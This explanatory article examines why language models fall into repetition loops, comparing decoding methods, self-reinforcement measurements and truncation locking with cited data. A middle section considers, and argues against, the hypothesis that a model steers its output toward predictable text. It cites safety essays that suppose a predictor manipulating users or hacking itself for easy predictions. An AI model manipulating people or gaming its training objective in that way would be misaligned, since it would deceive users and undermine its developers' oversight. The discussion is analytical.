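# What Remedies for Repetitive Text Reveal About Why Language Models Repeat

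## What is a repetition loop, and why might it look like a goal?

A language model is a computer system that assigns a probability to each word that might come next, given the words so far. A separate procedure uses those probabilities to build a reply or a story one word at a time. Sometimes the process gets stuck on a phrase and repeats it until the output reaches its length limit. This is called a repetition loop. It is the most noticeable form of degeneration, in which a model's text becomes repetitive, bland or incoherent.

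Some remedies for repetition change how the next word is picked, some penalise words that have already appeared, and some retrain the model. Because these remedies act at different points, their successes and failures are evidence about why models repeat.

In a well-known example of a loop from *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave the opening of a mock news report to GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with under 800 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). In the report, a scientist has found unicorns in a remote Andean valley, and they speak perfect English. The continuation starts plausibly, citing a study in a scientific journal and crediting researchers from the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México. Then it credits the same university again, as if it were a second institution, opens a bracket, and repeats the name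 again and again, separated by slashes, until the printed sample breaks off mid-name.

Holtzman and colleagues got that text with beam search, which searches for a high-probability sequence of words. When they gave the same network the same opening but drew each word at random, in proportion to its probability, the text was strange but didn't loop. It mentions "Bolivian Cavalleros", apparently a kind of cattle, and a professor who talks to Sky News about lunch.

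Newer models, far larger than GPT-2, still fall into loops. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that looping eased as models grew and their training data improved, then returned severely with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026; LLMs are large language models) calls failures like the unicorn example "tight loops", where a short phrase repeats word for word until the model reaches its output limit. The paper distinguishes these from "doom looping", in which a model writes thousands of words revisiting and rephrasing one uncertain fact without settling it.

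### From a table of probabilities to a text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most common English words are single tokens, while a long German compound such as *Energieinhalt* takes three. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates prediction with the phrase "So long and thanks for". Its example model gives four candidates for the next token, with the probabilities in the second column below. Real models spread probability over tens of thousands of tokens, but four are enough to show the arithmetic.

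| Next token | Learned distribution | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| the | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| your | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| that | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| *Entropy, in bits* | *1.75* | *1.35* | *1.93* |

The second column shows the learned distribution, which is the set of probabilities the trained network assigns before anything else acts on them. The decoder, a procedure outside the network, uses this distribution to choose a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so here it produces "all" every time. Pure sampling draws from the probabilities unchanged, so it produces "all" 44% of the time and "that" 8% of the time.

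Temperature, t, is a number the decoder uses to reshape the distribution before the draw. The decoder raises each probability to the power 1/t, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. At t = 0.5, this means squaring each probability. The 0.44 for "all" becomes 0.194, the four squares sum to 0.331, and rescaling raises the probability of "all" to 0.58. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution, which makes the less likely words more probable. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

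Entropy measures how uncertain the next token is, using the formula H = −Σ p log₂ p over the candidate tokens. It is 2 bits for four equally likely tokens and 0 when one token is certain. The learned distribution in the table is therefore fairly uncertain, and lowering the temperature makes it less so.

After "So long and thanks for all", Jurafsky and Martin's model gives "the" a probability of 0.77, "your" 0.17, "our" 0.04 and "of" 0.02. The decoder picks a token and adds it to the input, and the network computes a new distribution. So from the second generated token onward, the network is predicting the continuation of a text that is partly its own output.

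The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities at each step. For "all the" it is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Greedy decoding can miss the most probable continuation, because a slightly less likely first token may be followed by much likelier ones. In a toy example from Hugging Face's guide *How to generate text*, greedy decoding chooses "nice" after "The" because it is the likeliest next word. It ends up with "The nice woman", which has a probability of 0.2, while "The dog has" has a probability of 0.36. Beam search finds "The dog has" by extending several partial continuations at each step and keeping only the most probable few. The number it keeps is the beam width, which was 32 for the unicorn story. Even a wide beam can miss the most probable text, because there are far too many possible continuations to check.

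Perplexity measures how improbable the tokens of a finished text are, on average, under the model. It equals one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens. "All the" has a perplexity of about 1.7, while "All of", which includes a token of probability 0.02, has a perplexity of about 10.7. The lowest possible value is 1, which occurs when every token had a probability of 1. If each token of a loop had a probability of 0.99, the loop's perplexity would be about 1.01.

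### Where the cause could sit

The machinery has three parts that could be at fault: the decoder, the learned distribution, and the feeding of output back in as input.

A decoder that maximises probability can produce a loop even when the network is perfect. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a model knows this exactly. Greedy decoding will print heads forever. That is the single most probable sequence, yet a hundred real flips would all land heads less than once in 10²² tries. The loop arises because the decoder chooses the most likely sequence, while realistic flips require a typical one.

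Human prose may resemble the coin in this respect. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, so real writing repeatedly uses less likely but more informative words. If they are right, searching for the most probable text means searching for something no writer was trying to produce.

The learned distribution could also be wrong, giving repetition more probability than human text warrants. Even a decoder that added no bias of its own would then repeat too much. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) sorts the existing explanations into two families. One attributes looping to repetition in the training text and the other treats it as a property of the trained network, so both place the cause before the decoder.

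Feedback is a separate matter because it develops over time. In ordinary pretraining, a network learns to predict text in documents that already exist, but during generation it predicts from text that includes what the decoder has just added. Once the university's name has appeared three times in a row, those copies are evidence that the name recurs in this document. A fourth copy becomes more likely, and adding it makes a fifth more likely still. In this process, called self-reinforcement, the probability of repeating a span rises each time the span repeats. *LoopGuard* (2026), a paper on interrupting loops while the model runs, treats them as more than a surface problem of decoding because once output becomes repetitive, it tends to stay that way.

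These explanations can all be true at once, and feedback is hard to separate from the learned distribution. The network learned how strongly to respond to a repeated phrase, and feedback supplies that phrase. In the unicorn story, beam search may have picked the first repetition, the network's response may have raised the odds of another, and the growing run of copies may have kept the loop going. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which presents small models for transcribing documents, also describes degeneration as having no single root cause, with decoding failure only part of the explanation.

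### The predictability goal

All of the explanations so far are mechanical. Another reading is available, and the way developers train these models makes it tempting.

Pretraining scores a model on how well it predicts the next token in existing text, and adjusts its parameters to give more probability to the token that actually came next. Once a repetition loop is under way, the model predicts each new token almost perfectly. So a model that was trained to predict text well is now generating text that is very easy to predict. If a person did this, an observer might suspect that they had found a way to make the test easier.

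The predictability goal is the hypothesis that a model values predictable text and shapes its output to be predictable.

The worry is reasonable, and it arose first in other settings. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes it for a system that recommends content and has to predict how users will respond. Such a system can do better either by predicting more accurately or by changing who its users are, so that they are easier to predict. The AI safety essay *Self supervised learning and AGI safety* imagines a reader objecting that a powerful text predictor would manipulate people, or hack itself, to receive "easy-to-predict files of all 0's". The essay raises this objection in order to answer it, but such a file closely resembles the output of a repetition loop.

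Predicting text accurately is different from making text easy to predict, though, just as a weather forecaster can have an excellent record without preferring predictable weather. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, an essay on what language-model training rewards, calls mixing up the two one of the most common sources of confusion in the subject.

A further distinction matters more for loops. "The model wants predictable text" and "the model plus the decoder picks high-probability text" can describe the same page of output, but they put the preference in different places. With beam search, a programmer explicitly wrote the preference for high probability into the decoder. The network assigns 0.44 to "all" and 0.08 to "that", and would assign the same probabilities given the same input if the decoder picked the least likely token instead.

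If the network had its own goal of producing predictable text, that goal would have to affect those probabilities. Suppose that people follow "So long and thanks for" with "all" 44% of the time, and that "all" leads into more predictable text than "your" does. A network that only predicts should give "all" a probability of 0.44, while one that was steering toward predictable text might give it 0.60 because of what comes afterwards. The learned distribution would then be distorted before any decoder was applied.

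Another safety essay, *Self supervised learning and manipulative predictions*, describes a hypothetical system that names one material over another because the articles it will then have to read are easier to predict. A commenter, interstice, replies that such output will certainly look manipulative if the system always emits the single most probable sequence, because the probability of the text after a word then affects whether that word is chosen. If the system samples from the distribution instead, each word appears in proportion to the probability the model assigns it, regardless of how predictable the following text is. The selection rule alone can therefore make a system look as if it is steering toward easier predictions.

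### Reasoning from a cure to a cause

When a remedy stops a repetition loop, its success suggests an argument about what caused the loop. If a new sampling rule stops the repetition, the argument goes, the decoder must have been the problem, and if retraining stops it, the training must have been. If changing the decoder is enough, then perhaps the model never had a goal of any kind.

In medicine, inferring the cause of an illness from what relieves it is called reasoning *ex juvantibus*. The standard example of how it fails is that aspirin cures headaches, but headaches are not caused by a lack of aspirin in the brain. *Serotonin and Depression* (Lacasse and Leo, 2005) uses this example to criticize advertisements for antidepressants. The drugs raise serotonin, and their defenders cited patients' reported relief as indirect support for the idea that depression is a lack of serotonin. Even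 if the relief is real, it does not show that patients lacked serotonin.

A remedy can stop a repetition loop without revealing its cause. A decoder that forbids any run of three tokens from appearing twice would end the unicorn loop whether it came from beam search, a flaw in the learned distribution, feedback, or a network that really did favour predictable text. Because the rule would work in every case, its success can't help us choose among these explanations. The rule would also block legitimate repetition, such as an ordinary news story naming the university a second time.

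Some remedies reveal more than others about the cause of a problem. Suppose a patient's chest pain responds to an antacid but not to nitrates, which relieve angina. This is evidence that the pain doesn't come from the heart, though not enough to rule the heart out. The comparison is informative because the two drugs act on different organs, and a doctor would expect different results depending on the diagnosis.

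Swapping beam search for pure sampling in the unicorn story is a comparison of this sort. The network's parameters stayed the same, so the loop in that sample depended on how the decoder used the probabilities. But pure sampling produced gibberish, which is a reason to suspect that the probabilities were also faulty.

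## Does sampling instead of maximising remove the loops?

Besides the unicorn story, Holtzman and colleagues compared decoders on thousands of passages, and random sampling removed nearly all the loops. The experiment dates from 2019 and used one network that is small by current standards, so its exact figures are out of date, but the comparison is still clean because only the decoder changed.

### Five thousand passages

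The network was again GPT-2 Large, which was trained on web text. Holtzman and colleagues prompted it with openings of up to 40 tokens from web documents it had not seen in training, and generated 5,000 passages with each decoder. Each continuation ran until the network produced an end-of-document token or the passage reached 200 tokens.

A passage counted as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase, at least two tokens long, three or more times in a row. This definition misses loops that ended earlier in the passage and text that repeats an idea in new words.

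The table gives their main results. Top-k and nucleus sampling both discard unlikely tokens before the draw.

| Source of text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% |
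| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Top-k, k = 40, at temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

About 3,680 of the 5,000 passages ended in a loop under greedy decoding, compared with 11 under pure sampling and 18 under nucleus sampling. The human rate amounts to 14 in 5,000, and the differences between 11, 14 and 18 could easily be chance.

The beam search figure probably understates how prone the method is to repetition. Wider beams produced shorter passages, which had less room to loop. At a width of 64 or more, the search ended the unicorn story immediately after the prompt.

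Measured by perplexity, the text from pure sampling was less predictable than human writing. The average token (by geometric mean) had a probability of 0.044 in the sampled text and 0.081 in the human text. This is evidence against the predictability goal, which would have to show up in the learned distribution and so should have made the samples more predictable than human writing.

Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, found the same pattern with a GPT-2 Large fine-tuned on short stories. Stories generated by pure sampling had a perplexity of 25.67, compared with 16.33 for the human stories. They also contained slightly less repetition than the human ones, measured by how often a token had already appeared in the preceding 16, 32 or 128 tokens.

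Holtzman and colleagues attribute the high perplexity to errors that build up during sampling. When the decoder draws an unlikely token, the odd context makes the next prediction worse. Such errors could hide a slight bias towards predictable text in the network, so the result counts only against a strong bias.

### Cutting off the tail

Pure sampling removed the loops but produced text that few people would want to read. Holtzman and colleagues blame what they call the unreliable tail, the tens of thousands of tokens that each get a tiny probability at each step but together get too much. If the tail holds 5% of the probability, a 200-token passage will contain about ten tail tokens on average, and the chance that it contains none is less than 1 in 28,000.

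Nucleus sampling, or top-p, removes the tail at every step:

1. Sort the tokens from most to least probable.
2. Add up their probabilities from the top, and stop as soon as the total reaches a chosen threshold, p.
3. Set the probability of every remaining token to zero.
4. Divide the surviving probabilities by their total, so that they sum to one, and draw a token.

After "So long and thanks for", the words "all" and "the" have a combined probability of 0.77. Adding "your" brings the total to 0.92, which is above the threshold of p = 0.9, so the rule stops there and drops "that". Rescaling then gives the three remaining words probabilities of 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16.

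Top-k sampling, an older method, always keeps the k most probable tokens. With k = 2 it would keep "all" and "the". It uses the same k at every step, which is a problem because hundreds of tokens may be reasonable at one point in a sentence and only one or two at the next. The nucleus instead grows and shrinks with the distribution.

Two later papers offer explanations of why the tail is unreliable. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) treats the network's output as the true distribution mixed with a smooth one that gives every token a little probability. Training encourages this smoothing because the penalty for giving zero probability to a token that then appears is infinite. Cutting the tail roughly undoes the mixing. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) traces some of the error to the network's output layer, which has too few dimensions to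 represent every possible distribution over the vocabulary.

The size of the tail may not be the main problem, at least in more recent models. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran human-written text through five open models and checked which tokens each cutoff would have removed. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 discarded about 4% of the models' probability and 4.7% of the human tokens, so people chose tail tokens about as often as the models predicted. A likely difference is that writers pick improbable words that fit the context, while random draws from the tail often produce words that don't.

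Nucleus sampling is a remedy for gibberish. Its low repetition rate comes from the randomness it keeps, since pure sampling, which excludes no tokens, looped no more often. Removing more of the randomness brings the loops back. In Holtzman and colleagues' 2019 table, lowering k from 640 to 40 raised the repetition rate from 0.28% to 0.78%, and adding a temperature of 0.7 raised it to 8.86%. They found that the output of every random method they tried starts to resemble greedy decoding when the settings remove enough randomness.

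Cutting the tail improves text quality. On HUSE, which combines human judgements with a statistical comparison to human text, nucleus sampling scored 0.97 and pure sampling 0.67 (higher is better).

### Is good writing improbable?

Holtzman and colleagues tested whether beam search produces bad text because it fails to find excellent text with a higher probability. They compared human text with beam search text under the same model and found that the human text had a far lower probability. A 200-token passage at the human perplexity has a probability of about 1 in 10²¹⁸, whereas 200 tokens of a loop at 0.99 each have a probability of about 0.13. A better search for likely text would therefore not have chosen the human passage.

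They concluded that natural language does not maximise probability. They explained this by arguing that writers avoid stating the obvious, drawing on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of communication. They also predicted that larger models, trained on the same word-by-word objective, would be unlikely to solve the problem. Later work found that larger models loop less, which is some evidence against this prediction, though a model can loop less even if its most probable text is still not good.

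Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, measured the link between probability and quality. They asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 sentences from across the range of probabilities. Ratings rose with probability up to a point and then fell, a pattern the researchers call the likelihood trap. For a prompt reporting on the Atlanta Falcons' football season, a reasonable continuation had a log-probability of −74, while a far more probable one, at −14, went back to the start of the report and copied it. Texts beyond the turning point made up less than 0.5% of the total probability, so random sampling rarely reaches them, but a decoder that searches for high probability moves toward them.

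The turning point may exist because good text carries a normal amount of information. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, tested this on stories and news summaries. For each prompt, they estimated the entropy (the average surprisal) of the full texts the model would write, then compared it with how surprising each finished text was. Human-written texts and the best-rated machine texts clustered around the entropy, while badly rated texts were mostly much less surprising.

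This supports the claim that good text is not the most probable text, but it doesn't show that Grice's maxims are the reason. Human writers use the obvious word much of the time. In the study by Garcés Arias and colleagues, the median human token ranked first or second in the model's predictions. The mean rank was between 50 and 155 because writers occasionally used words that ranked far lower, and those words are enough to make a long passage improbable.

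*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) offers an explanation that needs no theory of communication. A good text can be less probable than a junk text because good texts share their probability among so many alternatives. If a scientific paper could have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and one training example in a trillion were instead one of ten junk texts, a perfect model would give each junk text a probability of about 10⁻¹³ and each good abstract about 10⁻³⁰. MAP decoding, which chooses the single most probable output, would always produce junk, while pure sampling would produce it once in a trillion tries.

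They then searched for the exact most probable responses of LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, to 1,000 prompts. The most probable response was empty for 70.7% of the prompts. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA trained further to follow instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. When LLaMA's most probable response was not empty, it often repeated the prompt.

A loop need not be the most probable text a model could write. The most probable text is often an empty one, since each added token can only lower the probability of the whole. Greedy decoding and narrow beam search find loops because they keep extending the text, and a loop extends it with little loss of probability. The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) gives another reason not to read much into a model's most probable output: any single text has so little probability that small errors in the estimates can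 decide which one ranks first.

Highly probable text isn't necessarily bad. When Yoshida and colleagues fixed the length of the output, the most probable texts from a translation model and a story model were nearly always fluent. This counts against the idea that probable text is inherently dull, but they only searched for texts of up to 12 tokens, which leaves little room for a loop.

### Choosing tokens of typical surprise

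If good text carries about as much information as the model expects, a decoder could enforce this at every step. Locally typical sampling, which Meister and colleagues introduced, tries to do so. It measures a token's information by its surprisal, which is −log₂ of the token's probability. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 0.1 has 3.32 bits. The information the model expects is the entropy, which is the average surprisal of the next token.

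At each step the decoder computes the entropy and ranks the tokens by how close their surprisal is to the entropy. It keeps tokens from the top of that ranking until their total probability reaches a threshold, τ (tau), then rescales the kept probabilities to sum to 1 and draws a token. For example, if five tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is about 1.96 bits.

| Probability | Surprisal, in bits | Distance from the entropy | Place in the ranking |
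|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 2nd |
| 0.2 | 2.32 | 0.36 | 1st |
| 0.1 (three tokens) | 3.32 | 1.36 | 3rd to 5th |

With τ = 0.2, the rule keeps only the token with a probability of 0.2 and excludes the most likely token. With τ = 0.95, it keeps all five tokens.

Although the rule can exclude the most obvious word, it doesn't break a loop that is already well established. Suppose the token that continues the loop has a probability of 0.99. Its surprisal is 0.014 bits, and the entropy is 0.08 bits if one other token has the remaining 0.01, or about 0.21 bits if 10,000 tokens share it equally. In both cases, the loop token's surprisal is within 0.2 bits of the entropy, while every other token's is more than 6 bits away. The rule therefore keeps only the loop token for any τ up to 0.99.

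The rule compares each token with the model's predictions, and inside a loop the model predicts repetition. Meister and colleagues point out that typical and nucleus sampling keep the same tokens when only a few are plausible. Chen and Wang (2026) prove in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* that nucleus sampling can trap a model in a loop this way and that pure sampling never does.

The measured benefit of typical sampling was modest. On the short stories, its repetition score was 0.30 or 0.31, depending on τ. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 scored 0.30, top-k 0.35 and human writers 0.28. Human judges gave the samplers' stories average ratings of 4.09 to 4.15 out of 5, and the human stories 4.12. Typical sampling had a clearer advantage in being less sensitive to its setting. Most values of τ gave a human level of repetition, whereas many values of k and p gave too much.

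One developer who tried typical sampling on his own text generator went back to his usual sampler after a few days because users noticed that the output was worse. He thought the rule favoured strange text wherever the text could go in many directions, such as at the start of a paragraph. The five-token example with τ = 0.2 shows how this could happen. His report is anecdotal, but there is also evidence against the theory behind the rule.

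If people favoured tokens of typical surprisal, typical sampling should discard a smaller share of human tokens than of the model's probability. Garcés Arias and colleagues found no such advantage. At τ = 0.2, typical sampling discarded 54% of the probability and 54.9% of the human tokens. At τ = 0.9, it discarded 8.8% of human tokens, the same share as nucleus sampling at p = 0.9.

### Steering the perplexity

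Top-k, nucleus and typical sampling treat each step separately. To see what happens over a longer text, Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Mirostat*, generated 900-token texts with the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and tracked how surprising the text was on average as it grew.

With small values of k or p, perplexity fell as the text went on and repetition increased (the "boredom trap"). With large values, perplexity rose and the text became incoherent (the "confusion trap"). With values in between, perplexity levelled off, as it did in the one human text used for comparison.

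One prompt described the 1943 meeting of the mathematicians Claude Shannon and Alan Turing. With p = 0.4, the continuation began repeating a sentence about Turing's work on a cipher, and its surprisal averaged 1.47 bits per token. With p = 1, which is pure sampling, the average was 6.34 bits, and the text drifted off topic to a ruling by the Birmingham City Police. The human continuation averaged about 5.3 bits.

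The upward drift in perplexity is further evidence against the network having a strong goal of producing predictable text. If it had such a goal, perplexity should have fallen over hundreds of tokens, most visibly when the decoder barely changed the network's probabilities. Instead, perplexity fell only when the decoder removed most of the candidate tokens.

Their remedy, Mirostat, lets the user set a target surprisal. After each draw, the decoder compares the chosen token's surprisal with the target. It keeps more candidates at the next step if the token was too predictable, and fewer if it was too surprising. With a suitable target, Mirostat held perplexity steady and avoided both traps.

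Basu and colleagues also found that repetition depended on a text's average surprisal and hardly at all on whether the text came from top-k, nucleus or temperature sampling. Repetition of whole sentences almost disappeared above roughly 2.5 bits per token. Mirostat does not prevent repetition below that level. With a target of 1.8 bits, its continuation of the Shannon prompt still repeated a sentence about a naval project.

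The curve alone can't show that low surprisal causes repetition, because repeated sentences are easy to predict and so lower the average surprisal. Mirostat is better evidence, since it sets the surprisal and the amount of repetition changes as a result. But it raises surprisal by allowing more random choices, so the result again suggests that repetition depends on how much randomness the decoder allows.

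### Which samplers are in use now?

Random sampling is now the normal way to generate text. La Rosa (2026) checked the default temperatures in July 2026 for *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, used 0.6. llama.cpp, which runs models on personal computers, used 0.8, and the programming interfaces of OpenAI and Anthropic used 1.0. Some recommended temperatures are much lower, such as 0.15 for certain Mistral models.

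Truncation is available almost everywhere. *Min-k Sampling* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes top-k, top-p and min-p as the mainstream methods. Min-p, from *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), sets its cutoff as a fraction of the highest probability. If the fraction is 0.1 and the top token has a probability of 0.44, min-p removes every token below 0.044, which keeps all four candidates after "So long and thanks for". If the top token has a probability of 0.99, the cutoff is 0.099 and only that token remains. Widely used software such as Hugging Face Transformers and vLLM supports min-p.

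Nguyen and colleagues report large gains from min-p at high temperatures. On school mathematics problems at temperature 1.5, Mistral 7B answered 18.4% correctly with min-p and 0.7% with top-p. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, dispute the wider claim that min-p is the better sampler. The original human evaluation omitted a third of the collected scores, and after Schaeffer and colleagues corrected for multiple tests, only one of twelve comparisons favoured min-p. When they tuned every sampler equally, min-p also had no consistent advantage on mathematics problems.

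La Rosa's experiments suggest how both could be partly right. Six of thirteen open models lost between 17 and 38 percentage points on a test of general knowledge and reasoning when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3. Truncation recovered most of the loss in the fragile models La Rosa tested it on. On the models that kept their accuracy, no truncation method beat plain sampling at 0.7 or 1.0.

Many of the fragile models' failed answers ran to the length limit, but this is weak evidence of looping unless someone also reads the text. For Llama-3.1, an AI reviewer judged that all the cut-off answers it examined at temperature 1.3 had degenerated, while all those it examined at 0.7 were coherent but too long.

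Researchers continue to develop new samplers, mostly to keep text coherent at high temperatures. *p-less Sampling* (2025) calculates its cutoff from the whole distribution and has no settings to tune. Min-k sets its cutoff at a sharp drop in the network's scores, so it keeps the same tokens at any temperature.

Sampling has not eliminated loops. Chen and Wang ran current open models with default settings and found that how often they looped depended on the kind of text requested. For prose, Qwen3-4B never looped and Llama-3.1-8B looped in 7% of its outputs. For structured text, Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of its outputs and Llama-3.1-8B in 16%.

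## Why does a loop keep going once it has started?

A repeated sentence can turn into a loop because each copy makes another copy more likely. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this self-reinforcement by giving a network a sentence repeated 100 times and recording the probability it assigned to each token in each copy. The network generated nothing, so no decoding rule could influence the result.

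The network had 750 million parameters and was trained on Wikipedia articles. It was tested on 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books, and 1,000 strings of random words.

In one example, the network tends to give "oranges" a higher probability after "I love oranges. I love" than after "I love" alone. A single earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens in all three sets of material. The average probability kept rising with further copies, then levelled off.

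The effect appeared even in random strings of words. As a string beginning "fría backed rounds Manganiello" repeated, the probability of "rounds" rose with almost every copy. The network can't have learned that string from Wikipedia, so it was responding to the repetition itself. Xu and colleagues suspect that the network takes a shortcut by copying whatever followed the same words last time. Later researchers look for the circuits that do the copying.

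Sentences that were more probable to begin with rose in probability faster when repeated and reached a higher maximum. This helps explain why greedy decoding loops so often, since it produces high-probability sentences, which reinforce themselves most. People rarely repeat a sentence straight away. In the Wikipedia text, only 0.02% of sentences (about one in 5,000) repeated the one before.

Part of the rise is reasonable, though, because it is measured with the same sentence already begun again. Someone who has written "I love oranges. I love" is fairly likely to write "oranges" next. The averages mix these easily predicted tokens with the first token of each copy, where a different sentence could still begin.

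Chen and Wang repeated the measurement on eleven open instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They tested up to 200 copies of English and Chinese sentences, lines of dialogue, list items and code. Because the probabilities are so close to 1, they report log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), where q is the probability of the token that continues the loop. The log-odds rose steeply over the first few copies, then mostly rose slowly. By the end, the median was about 6 in Llama-3.2-3B, meaning a chance of roughly 1 in 400 that the next token breaks the loop. In Gemma-2-9B it was about 18, or 1 in 66 million.

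### How long should a loop last?

Those figures describe a typical token, but a loop can break at any token and is most likely to break at the least certain one. To find out how long a loop will last, we need to combine the chances of a break at every token.

An unbroken loop has only one possible history, which simplifies the calculation. The repeated span and the number of copies determine every token in the context. That context determines the network's probabilities and the decoder's chance of picking the token that continues the loop.

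If a span has L tokens, the chance of completing one more copy is the product of L such chances:

Q = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_L

The chance that the loop lasts at least m more rounds is the product of the values of Q for those rounds, Q₁ × Q₂ × … × Q_m. This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any decoder whose behaviour depends only on the text so far and on fresh random draws. When Chen and Wang checked the rule by simulation, loops survived in 78.9% of trials, compared with a calculated 78.6%.

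Suppose a span has ten tokens and the network gives each of them a probability of 0.99 in every round. Under pure sampling, the chance of completing a round is Q = 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, and the chance of completing at least m more rounds is Qᵐ. Summing Qᵐ over all m ≥ 1 gives the expected number of further rounds, Q/(1 − Q), which is about 9.5, so the loop is brief on average.

With top-p at 0.9, the same loop never ends. The network assigns the loop token a probability of 0.99, which exceeds the threshold on its own, so the decoder discards every alternative and rescales 0.99 to 1. This removes the 1% chance of escape at each of the ten positions, and Q becomes exactly 1.

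One deviation is often enough to end a loop. Xu and colleagues point out that once the current sentence differs from the earlier copies, the model's tendency to copy them weakens.

Pure sampling always leaves some chance of escaping a loop, but the loop may still never end, because that chance may shrink with every copy. A loop can last forever only if the escape chances over all future rounds add up to a finite number. For example, starting from the second round, a loop with an escape chance of 1/n in round n would certainly end, while one with an escape chance of 1/n² would have a 50% chance of lasting forever.

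In practice, generation reaches its length limit long before it matters whether a loop would last forever. After 200 copies of the repeated text, the median chance of escaping in each round under pure sampling was still 10% in Llama-3.2-3B, but only about 1 in 6,300 in Qwen3-8B.

### When does the decoder remove the exit?

A position is locked when the token that continues the loop is the only candidate left. Chen and Wang derived a separate condition for this for each decoder, then checked the conditions against 150 repeated spans per model. The last column gives the range across the eleven models, counting a span as locked if every position in its last ten measured copies was locked.

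| Decoder | When a position locks | Spans locked |
|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | Never | 0% |
| Top-p 0.9 | The loop token has a probability of 0.9 or more | 71–100% |
| Temperature 0.7, then top-p 0.9 | A probability of 0.823 is always enough | 89–100% |
| Min-p 0.1 | Every rival has less than a tenth of the loop token's probability | 85–100% |
| Greedy | The loop token is the most likely one | – |

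For top-p, the converse also holds, because if the loop token has a probability below 0.9, the rule has to keep at least one other token to reach that total. Nine of the eleven models had at least 95% of their spans locked under this rule, while Gemma-2-2B had 71%.

Min-p can leave the loop token as the only option at a much lower probability than top-p can. If the loop token has probability 0.6 and every other token has less than 0.06, min-p at 0.1 removes all the others, whereas top-p at 0.9 keeps several. Greedy decoding picks the loop token even when it is only slightly more likely than the next candidate.

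A loop is inescapable only if every position locks. Suppose that nine of the ten tokens in the earlier example still have a probability of 0.99, but the tenth has 0.85, and two other tokens at that position have 0.10 and 0.05. Top-p at 0.9 keeps the 0.10 token, and rescaling raises the loop token to 0.895. The expected number of further rounds is then 8.5 instead of infinite. Truncation still lengthens the loop, since the expected number would be about 3.5 under pure sampling.

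Lowering the temperature can remove this last chance of leaving the loop. At 0.7, the probability of 0.85 rises to 0.94, so top-p keeps no other token and the loop is permanent again. The general threshold is the log-odds of 0.9 (2.197) multiplied by the temperature, which gives 1.538, or a probability of 0.823. On all eleven models, the loop typically became permanent earlier at this temperature, after 3 to 38 copies, compared with 5 to 110 without the lower temperature.

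The order of the sampling steps affects how easily a loop locks. Hugging Face Transformers applies temperature before truncation by default, so a low temperature makes locking easier. llama.cpp truncates first by default, so temperature can't create or remove a lock, because a lone candidate has a probability of 1 at any temperature. Applying top-k before top-p also makes locking easier, because the loop token then has a larger share of the total probability that top-p uses.

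Better sampling rules can fail once a loop has locked in, because the only tokens that would break the loop are unlikely ones, which truncation drops. Repetition penalties can break the loop by lowering the probability of the token that continues it, but some penalties stop growing before they have lowered it enough.

### Can a loop run to the limit without a lock?

It can, which weakens the case against truncation. Chen and Wang asked two models for structured text, such as tables, lists and data records, and counted how many of the 360 outputs looped until they reached the 3,000-token limit.

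| Settings | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' defaults (temperature 0.6, with truncation) | 59 | 54 |
| Temperature 0.6, no truncation | 53 | 40 |
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 24 | 0 |

Removing truncation made locks impossible, yet most of the loops remained. The drops from 59 to 53 and from 54 to 40 are each small enough to be due to chance. Raising the temperature to 1 made a much bigger difference.

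A loop's chance of surviving is the product of its per-token probabilities. At a probability of 0.99 per token, a loop has less than one chance in ten trillion of lasting 3,000 tokens. If there is only one rival token, sampling at a temperature of 0.6 raises that 0.99 to about 0.9995, and the chance of lasting 3,000 tokens becomes about 24%. The decoder can still leave the loop at any step, but the output may reach its length limit first, leaving the user without an answer.

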